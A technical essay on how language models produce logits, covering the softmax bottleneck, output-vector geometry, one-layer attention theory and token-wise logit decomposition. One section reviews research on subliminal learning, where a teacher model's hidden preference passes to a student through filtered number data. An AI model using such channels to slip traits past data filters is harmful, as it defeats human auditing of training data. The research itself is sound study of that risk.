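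| Mixture of softmaxes | 50 | 0.4% | 22.9% | 76.5% |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 200 | 40.0% | 51.4% | 97.3% |

The second kind of model averages several softmax distributions. The theorem doesn't apply to the average, in which a word that comes second in every distribution can come first. This may partly explain why the flagged words did so much better there. A constant added to each token's logit could also let a flagged word come first. These models had such constants, but in the only model for which Demeter and colleagues report them, the constants averaged just −0.13 for flagged words and 0.02 for the rest.

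The damage was severe for the affected words but small overall. One mixture model blended in predictions from counts of three-word sequences only where a flagged word was likely. This cut test perplexity from 645.6 to 306.7 on flagged words and from 67.4 to 67.0 on all words.

The results are weak evidence about current models, whose vectors have thousands of entries, and the penalty was already shrinking between widths of 50 and 200. A quick way to show that a token can get the highest logit is to use its own output vector as the final state and check whether it comes first. In GPT-2, " her" passes this test, as the Calvin University demo showed when it skipped the layers. A token that fails may still come first with a different final state. "Float" loses to "swim" on this test by 3.40 to 3.60, but the final state (1, 1) gives it the highest logit.

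### The limit set by the width

Parallelograms and hulls are both linear relations among output vectors, and a model with more tokens than dimensions must have many such relations. GPT-2's smallest version has 50,257 output vectors of 768 numbers each. At most 768 of them can be linearly independent, and the rest are fixed linear combinations of those. The logits of 768 suitable tokens therefore determine the other 49,489 in every context.

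The logits form a table with a row for each context and a column for each candidate. This table is the product of a matrix of final states and a matrix of output vectors, so its rank is at most the width n. Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, note that the table of log-probabilities has rank at most n + 1, because it differs from the logit table only by one number per context. The same table for the true probabilities of language probably has a much higher rank, in which case no choice of vectors reproduces it exactly. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

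Rank alone doesn't tell us how large the error is. For a single context with given output vectors, Ganea and colleagues prove that the lowest cross-entropy the model can reach (the logarithm of its perplexity) equals the highest entropy of any next-token distribution with the same average output vector as the true one. The model's best distribution matches that average and spreads probability as evenly as the average permits.

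For example, suppose the vocabulary is just "king", "woman", "queen" and "man", their output vectors form a parallelogram, and the true distribution is an even split between "king" and "woman". The average output vector is then the centre of the parallelogram. An even split over all four words has the same average and is as spread out as possible, so the best achievable perplexity is 4, while the true distribution has a perplexity of 2. Extra dimensions help by moving the vectors so that they no longer form a parallelogram, which leaves fewer distributions with the true average. Ganea and colleagues show that the lowest achievable cross-entropy falls as the width grows, provided that the new dimensions are independent of the old ones.

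### The same predictions with different cosines

By cosine similarity, "float" is much closer to "swim" (0.98) than to "fly" (0.22), but the predictions don't determine these values. If we multiply the second entry of every output vector by 10 and divide the second entry of every feature vector by 10, the two factors cancel in each inner product, so every contribution, logit and probability stays the same. "Float" now has the output vector (1.8, 4), and its cosine similarity is 0.41 with "swim" and 0.91 with "fly".

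One can often make this edit in a real transformer. The final normalisation usually multiplies each entry by a learned gain, so dividing a gain by 10 and multiplying the matching entry of every output vector by 10 changes nothing in the output, as long as the model keeps its input embeddings in a separate table. (If the normalisation also adds an offset, the offset needs the same division.)

More generally, let M be any invertible matrix, and replace h by Mh and each u_v by (M⁻¹)ᵀu_v. Then

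(Mh) · ((M⁻¹)ᵀu_v) = h · u_v

Adding the same vector to all the output vectors also leaves predictions unchanged, because it shifts all logits equally and the shift cancels in the softmax. Marconato and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that there are no other ways for two models of the same width to make identical predictions if, in one of them, the final states span the whole space and so do the differences between output vectors. If they don't, the parts of the vectors that never affect a prediction can be anything, so differences that are parallel in one model may not be parallel in another that makes identical predictions.

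The similarity bound holds in every basis but can be too loose to be useful. After the rescaling above, it allows fish to separate "swim" from "float" by up to 3.0 logits, although the actual difference is still 0.15. A large distance between two output vectors is therefore poor evidence that the model treats the tokens differently. Exact parallelograms and convex hulls are preserved under any invertible change of basis and any common shift, so the limits they place on the logits are properties of the model's predictions.

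Two models can make the same predictions yet have very different nearest neighbours by cosine. Cosines still carry information if training tends to produce similar neighbours, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) compared each token's 40 nearest neighbours by cosine in Pythia-410M and in a sibling trained separately on deduplicated data. The two lists shared 66% of their combined entries on average. The siblings' shared training recipe might explain the match, but for twelve tokens Madl found about the same overlap with RedPajama-3B, an independently trained model that uses the same vocabulary.

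### Low rank over whole continuations

The model's width limits the rank of the logits for a single next token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found a similar low-rank pattern across longer continuations, where the output step does not require it. Their table has a row for each history (an opening stretch of text) and a column for each pair of a continuation and a candidate token after it. Each entry is the candidate's centred logit when the model reads the history followed by the continuation. The columns for one continuation have a rank of at most the width. But the layers process history and continuation together, so each further continuation could add columns that are independent of the earlier ones.

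Golowich and colleagues used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations, keeping the 50 most likely candidates for each continuation. They computed the table's singular values, which measure the sizes of the independent patterns that sum to the table. In most models, the i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, an open model, α was 0.536. For an untrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo, it was only 0.374. Most of the low-rank structure appeared early in training.

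The value 1/2 matters because when α is above it, any desired accuracy can be reached with some fixed rank, however large the table grows, while below it the necessary rank grows with the table. Even so, if the law held exactly with α = 0.536, capturing 90% of the squared size of an unlimited table would take a rank in the tens of trillions. The finding is more convincing for the tables that Golowich and colleagues measured than for the set of all possible texts.

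They also used the pattern to generate text. If the table has low rank, the row for a target prompt should be close to a weighted sum of the rows for other prompts. They found the weights by regression. To continue the target, they ran the model on each of the other prompts followed by the tokens generated so far, took the weighted sum of the logits, and sampled the next token from its softmax.

The test used the smaller OLMo, with 50 Wikipedia prompts and continuations of 15 tokens. With other Wikipedia passages as the source prompts, the method stayed closer to the model's true predictions than either an earlier training checkpoint or the same model with a shortened context. Weights fitted only to the immediate next token worked at first and then got worse, so the longer continuations mattered. Golowich and colleagues also shuffled the tokens among all the source prompts, and among the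 continuations used for the regression, which turned both into nonsense. The results were worse but still beat the baselines, and the text clearly reflected the target prompt.

The target's content comes from the regression weights. Fitting them requires the model's logits on the target prompt followed by many continuations, so the model reads the target before generation starts. Golowich and colleagues suggest getting the weights from a different model but did not try it. The experiment also gives an accurate sum of logits in which no term corresponds to a part of the context.

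### A few dimensions for frequent tokens

Output vectors can also be similar for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of several thousand, in each of eight models. These are entries of the last layer's output that are extremely large on at least half of all inputs.

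In five of the models, the outlier dimensions push towards common tokens. The clearest case is a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters and 36 outlier dimensions. The table gives its results on 50,000 fragments of Wikipedia text.

| Dimensions kept | Next tokens predicted correctly | Distinct tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,120 | 43.0% | 7,504 |
| All except the 36 outliers | 34.3% | 11,116 |
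| Only the 36 outliers | 4.7% | 195 |

Removing 36 random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. With only the 36 outlier dimensions left, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the fragments. For the tokens they favour, the outlier dimensions add about as much to the logit as the other 5,084 together.

Because these dimensions are large on most inputs, they act almost like a constant added to the logits of common tokens, and the other dimensions have to outweigh them when a rarer word fits the context. This makes similarity between output vectors harder to interpret, since two common tokens may lie close together partly because both have large entries in these dimensions. In an OPT model and a Gemma model, however, the contributions of the outlier dimensions roughly cancelled, and removing those dimensions hardly affected accuracy.

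A smooth curve of logits is even less informative about which tokens belong together. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits in each context and found that the r-th largest is close to μ − α log r, where μ and α are fitted constants. Over the top 2,000 tokens, the fit had an R² above 0.99 in models of up to 3 billion parameters. But sorted random numbers from a Gaussian distribution fit this formula about as well. Training raises the slope α from about 0.2 to between 1.4 and 1.7. At a slope of 1.5, the tenth-ranked token is about 32 times less likely than the first, compared with 1.6 times at a slope of 0.2. Multiplying all logits by a constant also multiplies the slope, so some of this increase may just reflect a wider spread of logits in trained models.

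### Subliminal learning

If training raises the logit of one token by shifting the final state by Δ, the logit of every other token b changes by Δ · u_b, where u_b is b's output vector. The logits of tokens with nearby output vectors must therefore rise as well. Likewise, training that aims to raise only the logits of a token's neighbours should also raise the logit of the token itself.

Similarity between output vectors could explain subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the standard set-up. A "teacher" model, instructed to love cats, continues lists of random numbers. The experimenters discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names "cat" as its favourite animal more often than it did before training.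 Zur and colleagues proposed that "cat" and certain numbers are entangled tokens, so that raising the probability of one unavoidably raises the probability of the other.

Madl tested the shared rise directly in a simpler setting. The teacher was a Pythia or Qwen model fine-tuned to give a high probability to one target token, such as " seven". The student started as a copy of the original model and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text. The training loss left out the target, so the student never received a signal to produce it. Even so, the target's probability on neutral prompts rose from 0.00007 to about 0.5 in Pythia and 0.6 in Qwen.

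The tokens that rose most were neighbours such as " eight" and " nine". Across the vocabulary, the rise in a token's logit had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the cosine between its output vector and the target's. A single shift of the final state accounted for 99.5% of the variation in these rises, which is what the contribution formula gives for one added feature. The cosine predicts the rises less well because the shift need not point along the target's output vector.

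Madl then changed the output vectors or the training signal in Pythia-410M:

| Change | Target's probability in the student |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 |
| Make the target's output vector orthogonal to its neighbours' | below 0.001 |
| Same-sized edit using random directions | unchanged |
| Also leave the 5, 20 or 100 nearest neighbours out of the loss | 0.33, 0.21, 0.03 |
| Leave out random tokens of similar frequency instead | 0.49 |
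| No teacher: train towards 0.4 extra probability on the neighbours | 0.13 |
| No teacher: train towards 0.4 extra probability on random tokens | at most 0.0002 |

The orthogonal edit also shortens the target's output vector, which alone might make the token uncompetitive. The last four rows don't have this problem because they leave the vector unchanged. Together, these rows are strong evidence that, in this setting, a preference reaches the target through its neighbours.

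The setting is favourable, though, because " eight" is related to " seven" and the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of a few sampled numbers. When Madl trained students on number sequences to pass on a favourite digit, the digit's probability reached only 0.017. The orthogonal edit removed even this small effect, but Madl does not claim that entanglement is the main route there. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with false statements, the route was clearly different. Students picked up 63% of the teacher's effect when words of agreement and correction were left out of the loss, and 59% when the neighbours of those words were left out too.

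*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested whether similarity between output vectors explains how numbers can convey a preference for an animal, using prompts without any training. Each prompt tells a Llama model that it loves a certain number, then asks for its favourite animal. Across 18 animals and 1,110 numbers, the cosine between the number's and the animal's output vectors had an average correlation with the animal's log-probability of 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The similarity therefore accounts for perhaps 4% of the variation in the smaller model and 1% in the larger.

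This is consistent with the bound, which compares two candidates scored from the same final state. Here the number is in the prompt, and its effect on "owl" depends on how the layers process it. In line with this, Velmurugan found that in the larger model, copying the internal state at the answer position from one number prompt into another, halfway through the layers, largely carried over the animal scores.

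Nief and colleagues attribute the original effect to the fine-tuning method, LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The experimenter chooses the correction's rank. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the cat preference transferred best at rank 8 and the eagle preference at rank 64. Both transferred less at higher ranks and not at all when all weights were trained. The effect also depended on the context. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt but in only 12.9% under an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. The output vectors are the same under both prompts, so their similarity can't explain the difference.

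LoRA can't explain Madl's result either, because he trained all of the student models' weights and they still acquired a preference for the target token. The two studies seem to concern different effects. Nearby output vectors are enough to pass on a preference for a single token when a student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. When a student learns from sampled numbers instead, whether it comes to prefer an animal depends mostly on how training changes the earlier layers. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, much of that change was in the early feed-forward layers at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt.

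## One attention layer and the word statistics it learns

Fixed output vectors limit which logits a model can produce, but they don't determine which contributions it learns in training. The simplest transformer for studying those contributions has one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. One can write out its logits in full, and recent theory uses word counts to predict what the terms look like early in training.

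### The direct term and the attention term

Elhage and colleagues analyse such models without normalisation or biases, and the formula below leaves out positions as well. Let e_j be the embedding of the token at position j, and let n be the last position. The final state is e_n plus the outputs of the heads, so

logit(v) = e_n · u_v + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_nj · ((e_j W^h_OV) · u_v)

where h runs over the heads. The first term depends only on the current token. In the model without layers, it was the whole logit. Here the heads do part of the work, and the direct term tends to cover the word pairs that no general rule of grammar would predict.

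The second term is a sum over context tokens. In each head, a token's contribution is the product of two numbers, which come from separate parts of the head:

- The **query-key circuit** determines how much the head reads a token. It amounts to a table with an attention score for every pair of current token and earlier token. Softmax turns the scores in a given context into the weights A.
- The **output-value circuit** determines what a token promotes once the head reads it. Its table has an entry for every pair of earlier token and candidate, namely the amount the token would add to the candidate's logit at an attention weight of 1.

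With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, although the head stores it as a product of much smaller matrices.

Elhage and colleagues justify the separation by imagining two runs of the model. The first records the attention weights, and the second holds them fixed at those values, which makes the logits a linear function of the context tokens. A single attention layer resembles a Backpack because each head gives every token one fixed vector, e_j W_OV, and the context affects only the weights on those vectors. But a Backpack computes its weights with a whole transformer, while the attention layer computes them only from scores for pairs of tokens.

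### Skip-trigrams and "keep in bay"

A large query-key entry combined with a large output-value entry gives what Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram, which consists of an earlier token, the current token and a candidate next token. For example, if "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is "K", one of their models raises the logit of "nes", which continues "Knesset".

Most of the skip-trigrams found by Elhage and colleagues copy an earlier token. Some make up for the way the tokeniser splits words. " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". Certain heads therefore attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and promote "alph". To count copying heads, Elhage and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues of the output-value table. A positive eigenvalue means some weighted group of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads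 in one model mostly copied. The researchers warn, however, that a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

Splitting each head into two tables saves a lot of space but causes errors. Suppose a head gives "keep" a weight of α when the current word is "in" and β when it is "at", and that "keep" promotes "mind" by m and "bay" by y.

| Current word | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
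|---|---|---|
| in | αm | αy |
| at | βm | βy |

The head can raise both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" only if all four numbers are positive, in which case it also raises "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The effect of "keep" on the log-odds of "mind" over "bay" is α(m − y) after "in" and β(m − y) after "at". These effects always have the same sign, though their sizes can differ, but correct predictions require opposite signs.

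The rest of the model can compensate for these errors. The direct term can raise the logit of "mind" after every "in" and of "bay" after every "at", or a second head can handle one of the two phrases. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in trained heads and suspect that the benefits outweigh them overall, but they did not measure how much the errors reduce accuracy.

It would be a mistake to read a one-layer model as a list of independent skip-trigrams. The weights in each head sum to one, so every token's weight depends on the scores of all the others. This competition is enough for one layer to handle negation, which no log-bilinear model can. Take two heads that give nearly all their attention to "good" or "bad" in a neutral phrase:

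1. In the first head, "good" adds 4 to the log-odds of "happy" over "sad", and "bad" subtracts 4.
2. In the second head, "good" subtracts 2 and "bad" adds 2.

The totals are +2 for "good" and −2 for "bad". Suppose "not" promotes nothing and, in the first head only, has a much higher attention score than either word. In "not good", it takes up almost all of the first head's attention, which leaves the −2 from the second head. In "not bad", the second head's +2 is left instead. All four predictions are right and the interaction is 8, but "not" contributes zero to every logit, so a search of the output-value tables for large entries would miss it.

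### Learning the tables step by step

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives what these tables contain at the start of training. It simplifies the model enough to work out the gradients by hand. Each token's embedding is one-hot, with one entry per vocabulary token, all zero except the token's own, so the residual stream is as wide as the vocabulary. Each layer has one head, with a single query-key matrix, a value matrix and a learned score for each distance between positions. An output matrix W_O, whose columns are the output vectors, follows the last layer. In the simplest version, all weights start at zero, and training uses plain gradient descent with learning rate η on the whole dataset at once.

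**The first step.** All logits are zero, so the model gives every token the same probability, 1/|V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Each time token j follows token i in the data, the gradient raises the entry for that pair in W_O and lowers the whole row of i slightly. The result is W_O = ηB, where

B_ij = p(i) · p(j | i) − p(i) / |V|

Im and colleagues call B the bigram mapping. Nothing else changes in this step, because the error signal reaches the other matrices only through W_O, which is zero when the step begins.

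**The second step.** Now the value matrix begins to learn. The attention scores are still zero, so the head reads a plain average of all the tokens so far. What it can learn from this average is which tokens tend to appear anywhere before a given next token. The context mapping Φ records this:

Φ_ij = (1/T) Σ_k (1/k) Σ_{m≤k} p(token k+1 is i and token m is j) − μ_j

Here T is the length of the training texts, and μ_j is a constant that makes each column sum to zero. To leading order, the value matrix becomes η²ΦᵀBᵀ.

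In the third step, the attention scores start to change. For each training text, the gradient takes how strongly each context token promotes the actual next token and subtracts the average over the context. It assigns the difference to the pair of current token and context token. Averaging these differences over the data gives a matrix Q. If the words that "pond" promotes often come after "colourful", then "colourful" will attend more to "pond". The query-key circuit thus learns from the same statistics that determine what each token promotes.

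After s steps, the leading terms are sηB for the output matrix, ½s(s−1)η²ΦᵀBᵀ for the value matrix, and roughly (sη)⁴Q/8 for the query-key matrix once s is large. In a model with several layers, every layer starts out with the same terms.

The contribution of attention to the logits follows by multiplying the value matrix by the output matrix. Without constant factors, it is

softmax(·) X ΦᵀBᵀB = softmax(·) X ΦᵀΣ

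where X lists the context tokens, softmax(·) stands for the attention weights, and Σ = BᵀB. Ignoring the centring, an entry of Σ is

Σ_ij ≈ Σ_k p(k, i) · p(k, j)

in which p(k, i) is the share of all adjacent word pairs that consist of k followed by i. The entry is large when i and j tend to come right after the same words, so Im and colleagues call Σ the interchangeability mapping.

Interchangeability comes in even though the gradient only pushes toward the right next word, because the layer can affect the logits only through W_O, which at this stage contains only bigrams. To raise "fish", the value matrix has to write the words that come right before "fish", such as "big" and "the". W_O then raises all the words that follow those words, not just "fish".

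### Pond, fish and trout

In the terms of the general formula, a context token c with attention weight A_c contributes

A_c · Σ_w Φ_wc · Σ_wv

to the logit of candidate v, where w runs over the vocabulary. The token c suggests the words w that it tends to precede, and each of these passes its score on to the candidates that are interchangeable with it.

Suppose "pond" suggests "fish" with a score of 0.4, "duck" with a score of 0.2, and no other words. The figures are invented, and similarities are scaled so that each word's similarity to itself is 1.

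| Candidate | Similarity to "fish" | Similarity to "duck" | Gain from "pond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| fish | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| duck | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| trout | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| car | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.22 |

"Trout" gains 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26, even if it never followed "pond" in training. This is a simple form of generalisation, since the model applies something it learned about "fish" to a word that occurs in similar places. If the head gives "pond" an attention weight of 0.1, the contribution is 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.026.

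The last row shows the weakness of the mechanism. Σ compares words only by what comes immediately before them, and "a big" can precede "car" as easily as "trout", so "pond" favours "trout" over "car" by just 0.04. The real matrix would lower "trout" further relative to "car", because its entries grow with the frequency of both words, and "car" is far more common.

Im and colleagues give examples of all three mappings from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In B, "red" leads to "ball", "truck" and "dress". In Φ, the words that tend to come before "fish" include "pond", "lake" and "boat". In Σ, the words most interchangeable with "happy" include "sad", "scared" and "angry". The attention term therefore does little to separate opposites at this stage, because a context that suggests "happy" also raises the logit for "sad".

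These early contributions also differ from the PMI terms because B and Φ contain plain joint frequencies. Suppose "Barack" makes up 1 in 100,000 tokens and "Obama" always follows it. The entry for "Barack Obama" in B is then about 0.00001. If "of" makes up 3% of tokens and "the" follows it a quarter of the time, the entry for "of the" is 0.0075, which is 750 times larger. So frequent associations form first, even where rarer ones are much more reliable.

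### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem limits how far the true weights can stray from these leading terms. In a model with L layers and training texts of T tokens, it requires

sη ≤ min( 5/(8√T), 1/(12L) )

together with L ≤ √T/4, T ≥ 60 and a vocabulary of at least 500. It covers weights that start at zero and, with a few more conditions, very small random weights.

The condition covers only a short stretch of training. Im and colleagues tested the theory on a three-layer model, with texts of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of the 3,000 most common words in TinyStories. With these settings, the condition is sη ≤ 1/36, which holds for five steps at their smaller learning rate, 0.005, and not even one at the larger, 0.05. They trained for 3,200 steps (100 epochs, or passes through the data, of 32 steps each).

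Even within those five steps, the guarantee is weak for the attention scores. After step five, the coefficient on Q is about 0.00000002, and the theorem permits an error more than 1,000 times as large. The bound would be informative only if Q were enormous, but Q is an average of small numbers. The evidence that the theory describes attention scores therefore has to come from the experiments.

The predictions were much more accurate in the experiments than the theorem guarantees. At the smaller learning rate, the cosine between each learned matrix and its predicted leading term never fell below 0.998 over the 100 epochs. At the larger rate, all cosines were at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. At a cosine of 0.7, the predicted direction accounts for only about half of the matrix's squared size. The model was also still poor. Its loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for uniform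 guessing among 3,000 words, to 5.35, a perplexity of about 210.

Im and colleagues then removed the leading term from one matrix at a time in the model trained at the larger rate.

| Leading term removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.35 |
| Query-key matrix of layer 1, 2 or 3 | 5.35, 5.35, 5.36 |
| Value matrix of layer 1, 2 or 3 | 6.19, 6.53, 6.52 |
| Output matrix | 8.29 |

Removing half or more of a matrix is likely to do some damage, so comparing the rows is more informative than looking at the size of any one loss. The model does worse than guessing without the bigram term in its output matrix, but about as well as before without the predicted part of a layer's attention scores. The second result fits the theory, in which the scores grow last and most slowly. It also means that the predicted query-key terms contribute almost nothing to this model's accuracy, and that a nearly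 plain average of the context would work about as well.

### From the toy model to Pythia

Real transformers differ from this setting in ways that affect the logits. Here, one-hot embeddings and a residual stream as wide as the vocabulary let W_O store every bigram separately, so the width limits from the previous section don't apply. A real model is much narrower than its vocabulary, so some of its associations must overlap. The theory also leaves out feed-forward layers, which can respond to combinations of words in ways that the attention term cannot.

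Im and colleagues tested the predictions on training checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. They could not read token associations directly from its weights, so they fed the model each vocabulary token on its own and recorded the residual stream before and after every layer. They then compared the similarities between tokens' vectors with those the theory predicts from 100,000 samples of web text. For attention, they averaged the query-key matrices of each layer's heads and converted the result into scores between tokens.

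Early in training, the agreement was very strong in all layers for the vectors, and in all but the first for the attention scores. It then declined gradually, starting in the earlier layers. Removing each layer's feed-forward output made little difference except in the first layer, which suggests that the early feed-forward layers learn something similar to the value matrices. Individual heads began to specialise earliest in the middle of the network, judging by a comparison of layers 2, 13 and 24.

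This is good evidence that corpus statistics shape Pythia's early vectors, but much weaker evidence for the contribution formula, because the formula sums over the context and a token fed in alone has none.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replaced the output of every attention head with its mean field as models processed real text. A head's mean field is its average output over a large corpus given the current token. In early checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, the replacement hardly changed the loss, at least where the current token was common. The losses with and without the replacement began to diverge around the time the models learned induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time.

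If the substitute depends only on the current token, as this definition implies, then the other words in the context made almost no difference to early predictions. This agrees with the theory of Im and colleagues, in which the direct term grows in proportion to sη and the attention term only in proportion to (sη)³. They acknowledge that the associations they describe change the model's text very little at first, and suggest that later training builds on them. An early link between "fish" and "pond" could help the model learn longer sentences about both, but none of these experiments tests that.

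### Other routes from word counts to vectors

Several other theories derive the geometry of word vectors from corpus statistics. They mostly describe vectors after training, and their starting point is closer to PMI. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier result that models such as word2vec, which learn vectors from pairs of nearby words, capture the strongest eigenvectors of the matrix

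M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other. For pairs that co-occur about as often as chance, this is close to the PMI. It differs at the extremes. A pair that co-occurs ten times as often as chance gets 1.64 where the PMI is 2.30, and a pair that never co-occurs gets −2 where the PMI is minus infinity.

They use this to explain why the vectors for the months form a circle, both in word2vec-style models and inside large language models. In real text, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The eigenvectors of a co-occurrence matrix with this pattern are waves around the calendar, and the strongest two are a sine and a cosine with a period of one year. Using these two as coordinates places the months on a circle. Historical years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning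 gives an open curve with ripples.

The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, as long as the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. Many other words also vary with the time of year, and their statistics are enough to put the months in order. "Trout" gained from "pond" similarly, through words the two had in common.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) does the same for parallelograms such as king, man, queen and woman. In its model, words have binary attributes that determine how often two words co-occur. Suppose royalty and gender each multiply a word's chance of appearing near a given context word by their own factor. On a log scale the factors add, so "king" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "woman" for every context word. The parallelogram persists even after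 all the word pairs that make up the analogy are removed from the corpus. The derivation concerns word2vec-style vectors, but it gives a reason to expect approximate parallelograms among output vectors too, along with the limits they place on the logits. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to hierarchies of concepts.

In *Probability Signature*, Yao and Xu (2025) show that training pulls a token's output vector towards the average final state of the contexts it follows. Tokens that follow similar contexts should therefore get similar output vectors. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for word and context vectors learned together, with concepts emerging as principal components of the training statistics.

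Yao and Xu also ran an experiment that shows where pairwise statistics stop being enough. They trained small models to add two numbers between 11 and 20 to a third number, and varied the data so that different statistics could tell the numbers from 11 to 20 apart:

| What distinguishes the numbers | Additive model |
|---|---|
| Which answers they lead to | Learned the task and quickly put the vectors in numerical order |
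| Which third numbers they appear with | Learned the task and ordered the vectors more slowly |
| Only the combination of third number and answer | Failed, with all vectors pointing in nearly the same direction |

The last task was modular addition, in which answers wrap around after reaching a maximum. A number from 11 to 20 therefore gives no information about the answer unless one also knows the third number. A network with a nonlinear layer after the sum learned the task and also put the vectors in order. When Yao and Xu trained models with the Qwen2.5 architecture on parts of a large text corpus, pairwise statistics again matched the learned vectors well, especially for the most similar pairs of tokens.

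Adler and colleagues object that none of these accounts is enough for a model with many layers, because each layer changes the vectors in ways that depend on its attention. They started from the input embeddings and repeatedly applied their average attention and the model's own feed-forward layers. This procedure had no fitted parameters, and it reproduced how each token's average vector changes from layer to layer in models from GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3. A version based on co-occurrence counts did worse. But an average vector is not specific to any one sentence, and the heads tended to depart further from their averages on prompts that required more information from the context.

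## Exact splits of a deep model's logits by context token

In a model with one attention layer, each context token reaches the output in a single step, so its contribution through each head is an attention weight times a fixed number. In deeper models, earlier layers mix the tokens before later layers read them. In the phrase "fish in the pond", the first layer may copy part of "fish" into the residual stream at "pond", so a second-layer head that reads the stream there also reads some of "fish". To find how much "fish" adds to a logit, we have to follow it through every position and layer.

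Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, showed how to do this for an ordinary transformer. Their result has the form

logit(v) = β_v + Σ_k z_k(v)

where z_k(v) is the contribution of context token k to the logit of candidate v, and β_v collects whatever comes from constants inside the model.

### Following each token through the layers

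The method replaces the stream vector at each position i with several vectors that add up to it. One vector x_{i,k} holds what came from token k, for every k up to i, and a further vector b_i holds what came from no token in particular:

x_i = Σ_k x_{i,k} + b_i

Before the first layer, x_{i,i} is the embedding of token i plus its position vector, and all the other parts are zero. Each operation in the model then updates the parts so that they still add up to the true stream.

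1. For normalisation, each part subtracts its own mean, since the means of the parts add up to the mean of the whole. The method then divides every part by the standard deviation of the whole vector, held at its observed value, and multiplies by the learned gain.

2. Attention keeps the weights that the model computed. In each head, the part from token k at position i becomes Σ_j A_ij · (n_{j,k} W_OV), where n_{j,k} is the normalised part from token k at position j. The sum over j includes every position that "fish" has reached, so some of "fish" can arrive by way of "pond".

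3. The residual connection adds each new part to the old part from the same token.

4. A feed-forward layer starts and ends with a matrix, which can act on each part separately. The nonlinear function g between them can't. At each neuron, the method replaces g with its tangent line at the observed input z, so that g(z) = s·z + t, with slope s = g′(z) and intercept t = g(z) − s·z. Each part gets multiplied by s.

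5. The final normalisation works like the others. The inner product of each part with the output vector of v then gives z_k(v).

The bias vector b_i goes through the same steps, which add the offsets of the normalisations, the biases of the attention and feed-forward layers, and the intercepts t. The resulting bias depends on the context because the intercepts and all the frozen quantities do. It also generally differs between candidates, so β_v can make the model favour one word over another without that effect being attributed to any context token.

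Elhage and colleagues had already frozen the attention weights in models with only attention layers. The new steps handle normalisation and the feed-forward layers. They require more computation because the number of vectors grows with the square of the context's length. The calculation takes only one run of the model, but for 1,000 tokens, each layer has to update about 500,000 vectors instead of 1,000.

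### ΔLP

To turn a token's contributions into a single score, Oh and Schuler subtract them from the logits of all candidates, apply softmax again, and compare the probabilities of the actual next token v:

ΔLP(k) = log₂ p(v) − log₂ p₋ₖ(v)

Here p₋ₖ is the softmax of the logits without the terms z_k. The score is in bits, so a ΔLP of 1 means that token k's contributions double the probability of the next token.

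In the fish and bird example, removing fish leaves logits of 0 for "swim", 0.10 for "float" and 0.50 for "fly". The probability of "swim" falls from 0.43 to 0.27, which gives fish a ΔLP of 0.70. Bird contributes nothing to the logit of "swim", but it has a ΔLP of −0.15 because it raises the logits of the alternatives. So ΔLP accounts for the competing candidates, much as centring does.

ΔLP is not additive over context tokens. The scores of "fish" and "bird" sum to 0.54 bits, but removing both at once lowers the log probability of "swim" by only 0.37 bits. By the chain rule of probability, ΔLP can be summed over successive predicted tokens, so one can score a context word's effect on a whole name or phrase. If the context word consists of several tokens, Oh and Schuler subtract all of their contributions at once.

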